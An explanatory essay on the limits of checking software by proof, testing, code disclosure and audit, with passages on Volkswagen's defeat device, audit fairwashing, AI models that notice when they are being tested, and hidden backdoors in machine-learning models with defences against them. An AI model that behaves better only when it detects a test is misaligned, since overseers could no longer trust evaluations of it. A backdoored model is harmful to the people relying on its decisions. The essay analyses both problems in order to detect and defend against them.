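| Certificates found in advance, mostly by computer search | 40 |
| Running the machine until it stops, however long that takes | 183 |
| Reduction to another machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Most methods for proving that a machine runs for ever without entering a simple loop work by finding a suitable set of snapshots of the machine and its tape. The set must include the starting snapshot and none in which the machine stops, and no step may lead out of it. The machine therefore stays in the set and runs for ever.

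All 13 machines that needed individual proofs run for ever, but for some of them this is hard to prove. One enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the whole proof, except the parts for those two machines, into Lean, another proof assistant. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly bulletin, both machines also had Lean proofs by 25 July 2026.

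### Six states

With one more state, there are about 33 billion machines to settle. BusyBeaverWiki records 1,458,704 undecided machines in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The 608 counts several machines as one when an answer for one would settle the others. Without that grouping, the number is 1,303, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The list shrank from 999 to 608 in the last two months of that period, and BusyBeaverWiki credits much of September's progress to AI systems.

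Some of the remaining machines may stay undecided for much longer. One, called Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number *x* by 3*x*/2 and an odd number *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will never happen. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated chance of less than 1 in 10²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁴ that the machine ever stops. But this isn't a proof, and the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for decades.

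Machines that do stop can be almost as troublesome. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine whose running time exceeds a tower of eleven million tens, each the exponent of the one below. A second machine far exceeded that record the same month. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes these numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation. In principle one can confirm that such a machine stops by running it until it does, but in practice somebody has to find a proof.

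Larger machines can encode well-known problems. A 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 748-state machine stops if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the value of S(748).

### Who chooses the program?

About one in 14 million of the five-state machines needed an individual proof, and about one in 25 million of the six-state machines is still undecided. Hard cases are rare in both groups, but finding S(6) requires settling every six-state machine, so Antihydra alone is enough to prevent it.

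Turing's theorem, the budget theorem and NP-hardness all concern the worst case, meaning the hardest programs a checker could be given. The surveys of random programs and small machines concern typical cases. Typical difficulty is the better guide for a regulator if engineers write controllers without considering the checker, although their programs are not random either. The worst case matters when a manufacturer has something to hide, because it can look for a program that is as hard as possible to check and submit that.

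A manufacturer may easily find a faulty program that passes the regulator's test. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number *d* and performs the forbidden operation at step 2*d* + 3. A test of 4,096 steps caught every faulty program in his random sample, but a manufacturer can get this program past it by setting *d* to 2,047, which delays the forbidden operation until step 4,097. If the regulator doubles the length of the test, the manufacturer can increase *d* to pass again.

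A checker that reads the program would detect this countdown, but a manufacturer could instead hide the fault behind a problem that is easy to set and hard to solve. Suppose the controller scrambles any service code that a mechanic types in, using a standard cryptographic function, and switches off the filter if the result matches a stored value. The manufacturer chose the secret code first and quickly computed the stored value from it. To demonstrate the fault, a checker would have to find a code that works, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can do that in a reasonable time. An inspector could still refuse to approve the controller until the manufacturer explained what the stored value was for.

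## How much can testing show?

A regulator can't have a perfect analyser but can still test a car by driving it. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Given a correct program and any finite list of tests, a programmer could add a line that gives a wrong answer only for one input that isn't on the list. The new program would be faulty but would still pass every test.

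The argument fails only if the list contains every possible input. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, and a computer can try them all in a moment. But a function that averages two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion pairs a second would need almost 11 trillion years to try them all.

Bridges are easier to test than software, because a bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. Programs fail on particular combinations of events, and usually no single kind of stress makes failure steadily more likely. As Kroll and colleagues observe, a test therefore provides little evidence about untested inputs, even those that differ very slightly from the tested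 one.

William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can choose, for every program, a finite set of tests certain to expose any fault. Such tests always exist, because one input that triggers a fault is enough if the program has one, and any test will do if it has none. The halting theorem shows why no algorithm can always find them. Suppose a controller accepts a service code *n*, simulates some program M for *n* steps, and switches off the filter on the road if M has stopped by then. If an algorithm could always choose a finite set of codes certain to expose any fault, running those tests would settle whether M ever stops.

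### Three divided by the number of tests

Testing becomes more informative if the regulator asks how often the controller fails, rather than whether it can fail. Suppose testers draw each test independently and at random from the situations that arise in real use, and the controller fails in a share *p* of those situations. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It equals 5 per cent when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

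A controller with a failure rate above 3/*n* has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all *n* tests. If it passes them all, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, after 3,000 tests without a failure, this limit is one failure in a thousand.

This calculation does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The same 3,000 tests support the same limit whether the program has 65,536 inputs or 3.4 × 10³⁸, much as an opinion poll can use the same sample size in a small country or a large one. However many tests the program passes, the limit stays above zero.

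"95 per cent confidence" also doesn't mean a 95 per cent chance that this particular controller is good. If a manufacturer submits only bad controllers, every controller that passes the test is bad.

### A billion hours

The rule also applies to running time. If a program runs for *n* hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, the rate is below 3/*n* per hour with 95 per cent confidence.

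Some systems have to be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the aviation rule they quote leaves out software faults. Even this limit, by their estimate, leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. Showing by testing that a program meets the limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit a thousand times stricter.

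Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be about 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Simulated copies are cheaper, but their inputs come from a model of the world that may be wrong.

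What matters is how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second and keep the same target for a ten-hour mission:

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected testing time before the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so it belongs in the top row. Systems that act rarely, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, are better candidates for testing. If a shutdown system is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support the claim that it meets that limit. Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

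According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, but another part acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Developers usually fix a program when a test fails and then continue testing. Statisticians have tried to predict the program's final reliability from the record of failures and fixes. Littlewood and Strigini describe such a record for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves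 reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one bug was removed, but on only 0.08 per cent after six were removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target for a ten-hour mission after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

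Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using several versions can still improve reliability, but showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program, because testers have to wait for joint failures.

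Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with somebody's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. They describe the initial beliefs by two numbers, *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

An observer who treats all failure rates as equally plausible at the start has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the chance becomes *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer sees an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. The observer is also 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, which agrees with the earlier rule.

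Someone with strong initial beliefs can reach stronger conclusions, but then the test contributes little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Later Bayesian work adds a separate probability that the program has no faults. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure before testing that a program is fault-free, and it then runs for a year without failing. The chance that it fails in the following year is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever she believes about the failure rate of a faulty program, compared with 50 per cent for the observer who started with no information. The engineer's chance of ever seeing a failure is at most 10 per cent, so she can make claims about a period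 much longer than the test.

Her 90 per cent needs some justification, which a company's record could provide. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after ten successes in ten projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project an 11/12 chance of success. But this requires knowing that the ten earlier programs were free of faults, which testing alone can't establish. A proof about the program's code is a more promising justification. Without one, the older conclusion mostly holds. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put a limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but says that in practice the limit isn't low enough for systems such as avionics.

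### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars offer the largest public test of these calculations. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to be compared with that record. Their main results, all at 95 per cent confidence, are in miles:

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
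|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 per cent, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The bottom row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

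In 2016 Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which took over Google's project, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It has also reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would have taken the total past 275 million in July.

But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it can't show whether the death rate is lower.

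The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The fleet had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

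The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers.

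These results apply to the roads where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The national death rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it covers motorways, country lanes and motorcycles. It also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

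At 4 million miles a week, the 11 billion miles in the bottom row of the table would take more than fifty years. But that is the distance needed to detect a modest improvement. If driverless cars cause 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough for a better than four-in-five chance of showing that their death rate is lower. Waymo could cover that distance by early 2028 at the same pace.

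### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The reliability of the function that averages two numbers may also depend on how it is used. The obvious code adds the numbers and halves the sum, but the sum of two very large 64-bit numbers doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the computer drops the top digit and the answer is wrong. A company that averages delivery distances might never see this error, because its numbers are far too small to cause it.

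The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 to a fault of this type. Its guidance software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but the new rocket's faster flight produced a number too big for the 16 bits set aside for it. A program may also detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's did.

The tests may also not be independent. Three thousand drives along the same road on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than three thousand sampled from a year of ordinary driving.

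Another assumption is that the program stays the same. Strictly, testing must start again with each new version, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident in a repair by testing is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Engineers may be able to keep some of the earlier test evidence if they can show from the code that a change cannot affect the filter.

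Waymo's 271.3 million miles span years of changes to its software. One change concerned school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the bus is stopped with its red lights flashing. Investigators documented Waymo's cars passing stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said it had finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these incidents would not appear in its crash statistics, which can be excellent even if its cars break a specific rule.

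Finally, somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens. Testers call whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones an *oracle*, and the lack of a reliable one is the oracle problem. For the filter rule, a sensor in the exhaust pipe is enough. For a program that forecasts the weather in 2060 or decides who should get a loan, the right answer may be unknown or disputed. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If testers notice only half of the failures, *n* tests with no recorded failure support a limit of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

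Testers often make do with a partial oracle. They may not know the shortest route from Leeds to Naples, but they know that it shouldn't get longer when a new road opens. They can also compare two programs that do the same job, though both may make the same mistake.

### Looking for trouble

Random samples of ordinary use are good for estimating how often a program fails. They are a slow way to find rare faults, so testers also choose inputs that are more likely to expose them.

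Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of its decisions that occurred, so full branch coverage needs at least one test where the car is driving and one where it isn't. Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't expose a fault in code they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence. For example, the averaging function has only one line, so testing it with 2 and 4 gives full coverage but misses the fault.

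In property-based testing, a programmer writes down a property that should always hold, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that violates it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with a tool called QuickCheck. For the averaging function, the property might be that the result lies between the two inputs. Almost half of all pairs of 64-bit numbers have a sum that is too large, so a tool that draws both numbers at random would probably expose the fault within a few tries. It would then look for a simpler failing pair to make the problem easier to understand. The programmer doesn't need to know the correct average of each pair, which eases the oracle problem. But the property has to be strong enough to rule out wrong answers, and a function that always returns the smaller number would pass this one.

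Fuzzing means automatically generating unusual inputs, often to see whether they crash a program. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters could crash or hang at least a quarter of the standard utilities on the versions of Unix they tried. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program run. When a slightly changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

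A fuzzer can find some inputs much faster if it tracks which instructions run. Suppose a controller switches off the filter when it receives a secret eight-byte code. A random guess has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of being right. But if the controller checks the code one byte at a time, each correct byte takes it to a new instruction, and a fuzzer that detects this needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 2,048 in all. This method fails against a scrambled code like the dishonest manufacturer's, because a nearly correct guess then looks no better than a bad one.

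By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 security vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. But a million fuzzed inputs without a crash do not show that a program will fail at most three times in a million in real use, because the fuzzer didn't draw its inputs from real use. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will also miss a fault that makes a payroll program pay everybody the wrong amount without crashing.

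Even a heavily fuzzed program can contain code that the fuzzer never reaches. In November 2024 Google reported 26 new vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found after a language model wrote additional test programs for it. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the web, and had probably been there for twenty years. OSS-Fuzz had been testing OpenSSL for years, but Google said the test programs people had written could not have found it.

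## Would disclosing the source code or ordering an audit settle the matter?

Few of the people a program affects can test it. A bank, for example, doesn't usually let a rejected applicant run its loan software repeatedly to see what would have changed the result. Legal scholars have therefore proposed two remedies: making companies and public bodies disclose their source code, and letting independent auditors examine how the programs behave.

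### The case for openness

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described errors in software that decides who receives public benefits. Colorado's system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. Its programmers had in effect rewritten the law, and the people who lost benefits couldn't see how. Citron called this adjudication in secret. She and Frank Pasquale later argued that scoring systems, such as those for credit, must be transparent, and Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) examined secrecy in technology and finance firms. According to a post on the LSE's website, people broadly agree that opaque programs that make life-and-death decisions in war are unacceptable, but seem resigned to opaque programs in business.

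The argument for disclosure is strong. Nobody can contest a rule without seeing it, and a faulty rule in a program harms everyone it is applied to. There are precedents too, since American regulations have required airline reservation systems to disclose how they display flights.

An audit can be done without source code. In 2014, Christian Sandvig, a communications scholar, and his colleagues proposed that researchers test internet platforms for discrimination from the outside, by comparing the results for users who differ in one respect. Ian Ayres had used this method in a study published in 1991. He had people negotiate for new cars using the same bargaining strategy, and dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than white men, though no dealer had a written rule that someone could have found.

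An audit can show that a program treats people differently without explaining why. Kroll and colleagues describe a 2015 study of online advertising in which changing a user's gender changed how often they saw advertisements for high-paying jobs. The researchers could show that gender caused the difference, but not how.

### Two years in plain sight

Anyone can read the code of OpenSSL, the encryption library with the twenty-year-old fault. The library also contained a more famous fault, called Heartbleed. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message, state its length and ask for the message back. The server didn't check the stated length. If somebody sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords.

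This was a common programming error, but it passed the project's review and went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding errors of this type missed it because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were looking for. The error was easy to understand once somebody looked closely at the right lines, and some programming languages make it impossible to write, so Turing's theorem does not explain why it was missed.

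Heartbleed was an accident. A programmer who plants a flaw deliberately can make it harder to find. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest try to write a simple program that does something malicious, such as miscounting votes, but looks harmless to other programmers who read it. Malicious code also sat undetected for years in Juniper's network security products, even though experts had reviewed them.

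Source code is even less informative when a program learns its rule from data, because the code shows how the developer trained the model but not what the model learned. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that even a list of the variables and their weights is not enough, and that regulators also need information about the training data. Some systems also keep learning while people use them, so the disclosed version may be out of date by the time someone reads it.

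Disclosure also doesn't prove that an agency used the program it disclosed. Even if it did, an official could choose the result. Suppose an agency publishes the code for a visa lottery, which draws a random number for each applicant. An official could run the program a thousand times and keep the run in which a cousin wins, and every run would follow the published code exactly. The program could log its runs, but the official might edit the log.

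Publication can also do harm. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, people who cheat would avoid them, and publishing a full record of its decisions would expose people's finances. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) therefore recommends full disclosure to oversight bodies but not to the public. This prevents most of the harm, but the overseers will find the code just as hard to read as the public would.

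### Evidence by design

Kroll and colleagues, and Desai and Kroll in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, conclude from Rice's theorem that no fixed standard of review will reveal misbehaviour in every program that a company might disclose. They therefore want developers to produce evidence while they build the software.

A developer can divide a program into parts that others can check separately, use a language that rules out errors like Heartbleed, or supply a proof that a computer can check. The visa agency could use cryptography to commit publicly to one program and one source of random numbers before it knew who had applied, so rerunning the draw would be pointless. Kroll and colleagues argue that such methods are much more powerful than anything an overseer can add to a finished system.

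In his slides *Algorithms and The Law*, Desai adds that the theorems are not "a free pass" for companies. Outsiders may have no general test that works on every program, but a developer can still guarantee some properties of a program built for analysis. He acknowledges that this leaves out many systems already in use, including search engines, spam filters and social media feeds.

Desai goes further and suggests treating unlawful discrimination like a crash. Since no tool can detect every possible crash in every program, he concludes that testing an algorithm to show that it doesn't discriminate is "unworkable". This doesn't follow, because a regulator who suspects one lender has to judge only one program. A loan program that always answers within a second is also much easier to analyse than the programs in Turing's proof.

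Discrimination is also often a difference in rates between groups, which an auditor can estimate without knowing how the program works. If the auditor draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from a lender's applicants, the difference between their approval rates will be within about 4.4 percentage points of the difference among all the applicants, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Bias that isn't in the code

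Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made the case for audits in a reply to Kroll and colleagues. She argued that technical tools can't reliably prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. For example, an employer's program might not use race at all and rank applicants by how closely they resemble employees who stayed a long time. If previous managers drove out their Black employees, the program may prefer white applicants. Even with a correct proof that the program doesn't use race, the employer would still need to check whom it hired.

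The two sides also disagreed about what an employer may do after finding bias. In 2003 New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well. Kroll and colleagues suggested that the ruling might stop an organisation from correcting an algorithm once an audit had found a disparity. Kim thought they had misread the ruling. In her view, the city erred by taking something away from identifiable people because of race, and an employer may still change an algorithm for future applicants.

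Kim is more convincing about discrimination between large groups, but her case is weaker for rules that affect very few people. Kroll and colleagues note that a postal code, a gender and a birth month are often enough to single out an individual. If a program uses such a combination to penalise one applicant in 100,000, a random sample of 2,000 has only a 2 per cent chance of including anyone affected, so an auditor would probably find nothing wrong.

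Support for audits has continued to grow. In *Algorithmic Auditing*, Goodman and Trehu (2023) credit audits with much of what people know about the effects of algorithms in use. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professional auditors, with financial auditing as a model. But unlike financial auditors, who can inspect a company's books, many algorithm auditors see only how a system responds to their queries.

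### What the makers must already know

Kroll (2018) later argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and somebody decided it was good enough to use. An advertising company may be unable to explain why a person saw a particular advertisement, but it spends money on the system because it has measured the results. A regulator can ask for those measurements, along with the design documents and the tests.

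Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed people repay their loans. The correlation may be real, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress up once they found out. A competent lender would reject the model, and an overseer can ask whether the lender checked. Kroll accepts that mathematics limits what anyone can learn about some programs, but he thinks designers can avoid those limits. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

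This argument is good on who should have to produce the evidence, but less convincing on what the evidence will show. If a company releases a model because it scored well on a test and customers wanted it, a regulator with a full account of those reasons would still know little about how the model behaves in unusual cases. Kroll's approach also relies on the company to describe its system honestly.

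### Volkswagen

Volkswagen used software to cheat on American emissions tests. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers while the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. It then limited the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. On the road, the car released most of the nitrogen oxides it produced.

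Any number of laboratory tests would have given the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on real roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that had not set out to catch Volkswagen. They drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory.

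Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

The road tests worked because the software could not distinguish a drive with measuring equipment from any other drive, and because the researchers could measure the gas directly instead of relying on the car's own readings. Reading the code could also have worked, at least for somebody who knew what to look for. Computer scientists later examined copies of the engine software and found the condition that detected the test, under a name that suggested noise control.

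Within days of the admission, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The European Union has required a road test with portable equipment for new models since September 2017 and for all new cars since September 2019. At first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The rules still restrict temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer knows roughly what to expect, but it can no longer program cars for one fixed pattern of speeds.

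### When the lender knows the questions

Other companies can do what Volkswagen did, often with less effort. Suppose the law requires a lender's approval rates for men and women to be within 10 percentage points of each other. An auditor sends the lender 1,000 invented applications, half from men and half from women. The lender's program would approve 300 of the men and 225 of the women, or 60 and 45 per cent. The lender can pass the audit by approving 25 more of the invented women, which raises their rate to 50 per cent, and still refuse real women as before.

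*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an auditor cannot detect that a company has faked its answers. The auditor gets all its information through one channel that the company controls, and the company knows both the auditor's questions and the formula for judging the answers. The company can then send its real answers if they would pass, and otherwise work out a set that would pass and send that instead. Either way, the auditor receives what a fair company might have sent, so the audit establishes only that the answers it received were fair.

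The result no longer holds if the auditor can get some answers another way, for example from real customers who applied with the same details. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how many of these checks are necessary. If the company changed *m* of its *n* answers, the auditor checks *k* answers at random, and each check on a changed answer exposes it, the chance of catching the company is

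1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ.

If 25 of the 1,000 answers were changed, 20 checks would catch the lender about 40 per cent of the time, and 120 checks about 95 per cent of the time. The second figure follows from the rule of three again, since 3/120 is 2.5 per cent, the share of answers changed.

An auditor can also use knowledge of what honest answers should look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor sets a range of plausible models in advance and flags any company whose answers fall outside it. The method raises no false alarms if every honest model is within the range, but that assumption may not hold. It also misses any company whose altered answers stay within the range.

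Large models make audits easier to manipulate because they can fit almost any pattern of answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that a company with such a model can always manipulate a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, even if the regulator knows what type of model it is. The paper recommends giving regulators more than black-box access. Even an honest audit's results may soon stop applying, because a company can present one model to the auditor and deploy another afterwards, as *Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes.

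### Models that notice tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but AI models can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Suppose a tester gives two models the same opportunity to attack a stranger's software. The newer model attacks less often, but its output also mentions more often that the situation may be a test.

The lower attack rate would be hard to interpret, because the newer model might behave better in general or only when it detects signs of a test. Counting attacks can't distinguish these explanations, just as laboratory emissions tests couldn't distinguish a clean car from a Volkswagen programmed to reduce its emissions during tests. Comments about testing in a model's output are also imperfect evidence, since the model might detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

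The tester could tell the model that its target is a real person unconnected to the test. But if the model then attacked less often, that could be because it cared about the person or because it took the message as part of the test.

More realistic tests would help, as they did with cars, but testing AI models is harder. Nitrogen oxides are the same gases wherever a car emits them. A realistic test of an AI model's attack on a stranger's software needs a target that looks like a stranger's software, and using a stranger's actual software may harm that person.

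### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

An auditor with full access to a model may still be unable to find what its developer has hidden. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in 2025 at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to decide which tax returns deserve a closer look. The model is right 90 per cent of the time, but its developer, Eve, has secretly built it to pass fraudulent returns that contain a small change, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address. Eve sells this service to tax evaders. This type of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal it because honest taxpayers almost never make the secret change.

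Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for certain types of neural network, a developer can hide a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with every weight disclosed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through false labels in its training data. But in that case, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out what triggers the backdoor, though those examples may be hard to get.

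Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the tax authority needs to find the backdoor at all. Washing your hands removes germs you can't see, and does no harm if there are none. An idea from the 1980s called self-correction does the same for software.

Take a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but keeps only the last three digits, so that 437 + 845 gives 282. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of questions, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. A user who wants 437 + 845 can do the following:

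1. Pick a random number, say 681.
2. Ask the program for 437 + 681, which should give 118.
3. Ask it for 845 − 681, which should give 164.
4. Ask it for 118 + 164, which should give 282.

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the procedure 300 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer is less than one in a thousand. The user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

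This version would not stop Eve, because the second step always includes the number 437 and she could corrupt every sum that contains it. Goldwasser and colleagues need random questions that each look, on their own, like an ordinary case. They can construct such questions when the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. The right answer for one case then follows from the answers to several related random cases.

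Eve's model gives correct answers for most ordinary inputs, and the buyer can confirm this by testing. Such tests provide little evidence about a rare secret input, but the procedure avoids querying the model on that input directly. It uses the model's average accuracy to get a reliable answer for each particular input, and it needs only black-box access.

An older defence, called randomised smoothing, runs the model on slightly altered versions of the same input and combines the outputs. This can protect a model that hasn't been tampered with against small disturbances in its input, but Eve can defeat it by corrupting the outputs for every input near the one she cares about.

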